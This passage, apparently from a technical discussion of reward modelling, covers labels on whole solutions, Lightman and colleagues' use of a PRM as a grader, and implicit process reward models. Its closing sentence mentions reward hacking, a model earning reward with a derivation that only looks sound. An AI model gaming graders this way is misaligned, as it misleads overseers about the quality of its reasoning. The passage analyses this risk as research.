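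Labels on whole solutions can also provide process information if they reflect the reasoning as well as the answer. In one experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a large PRM to judge whole solutions, so a right answer reached by wrong reasoning could count as a failure. Outcome reward models trained on these judgements were noticeably better at choosing answers than models trained on final-answer checks. An implicit PRM could learn from the same kind of label. If graders rejected solutions without a derivation, stating the memorised answer would lower the chance of approval, and that step would lose credit. The scores would then depend on how reliably the graders judged the reasoning, and a model could earn reward by writing a derivation that only looked sound.
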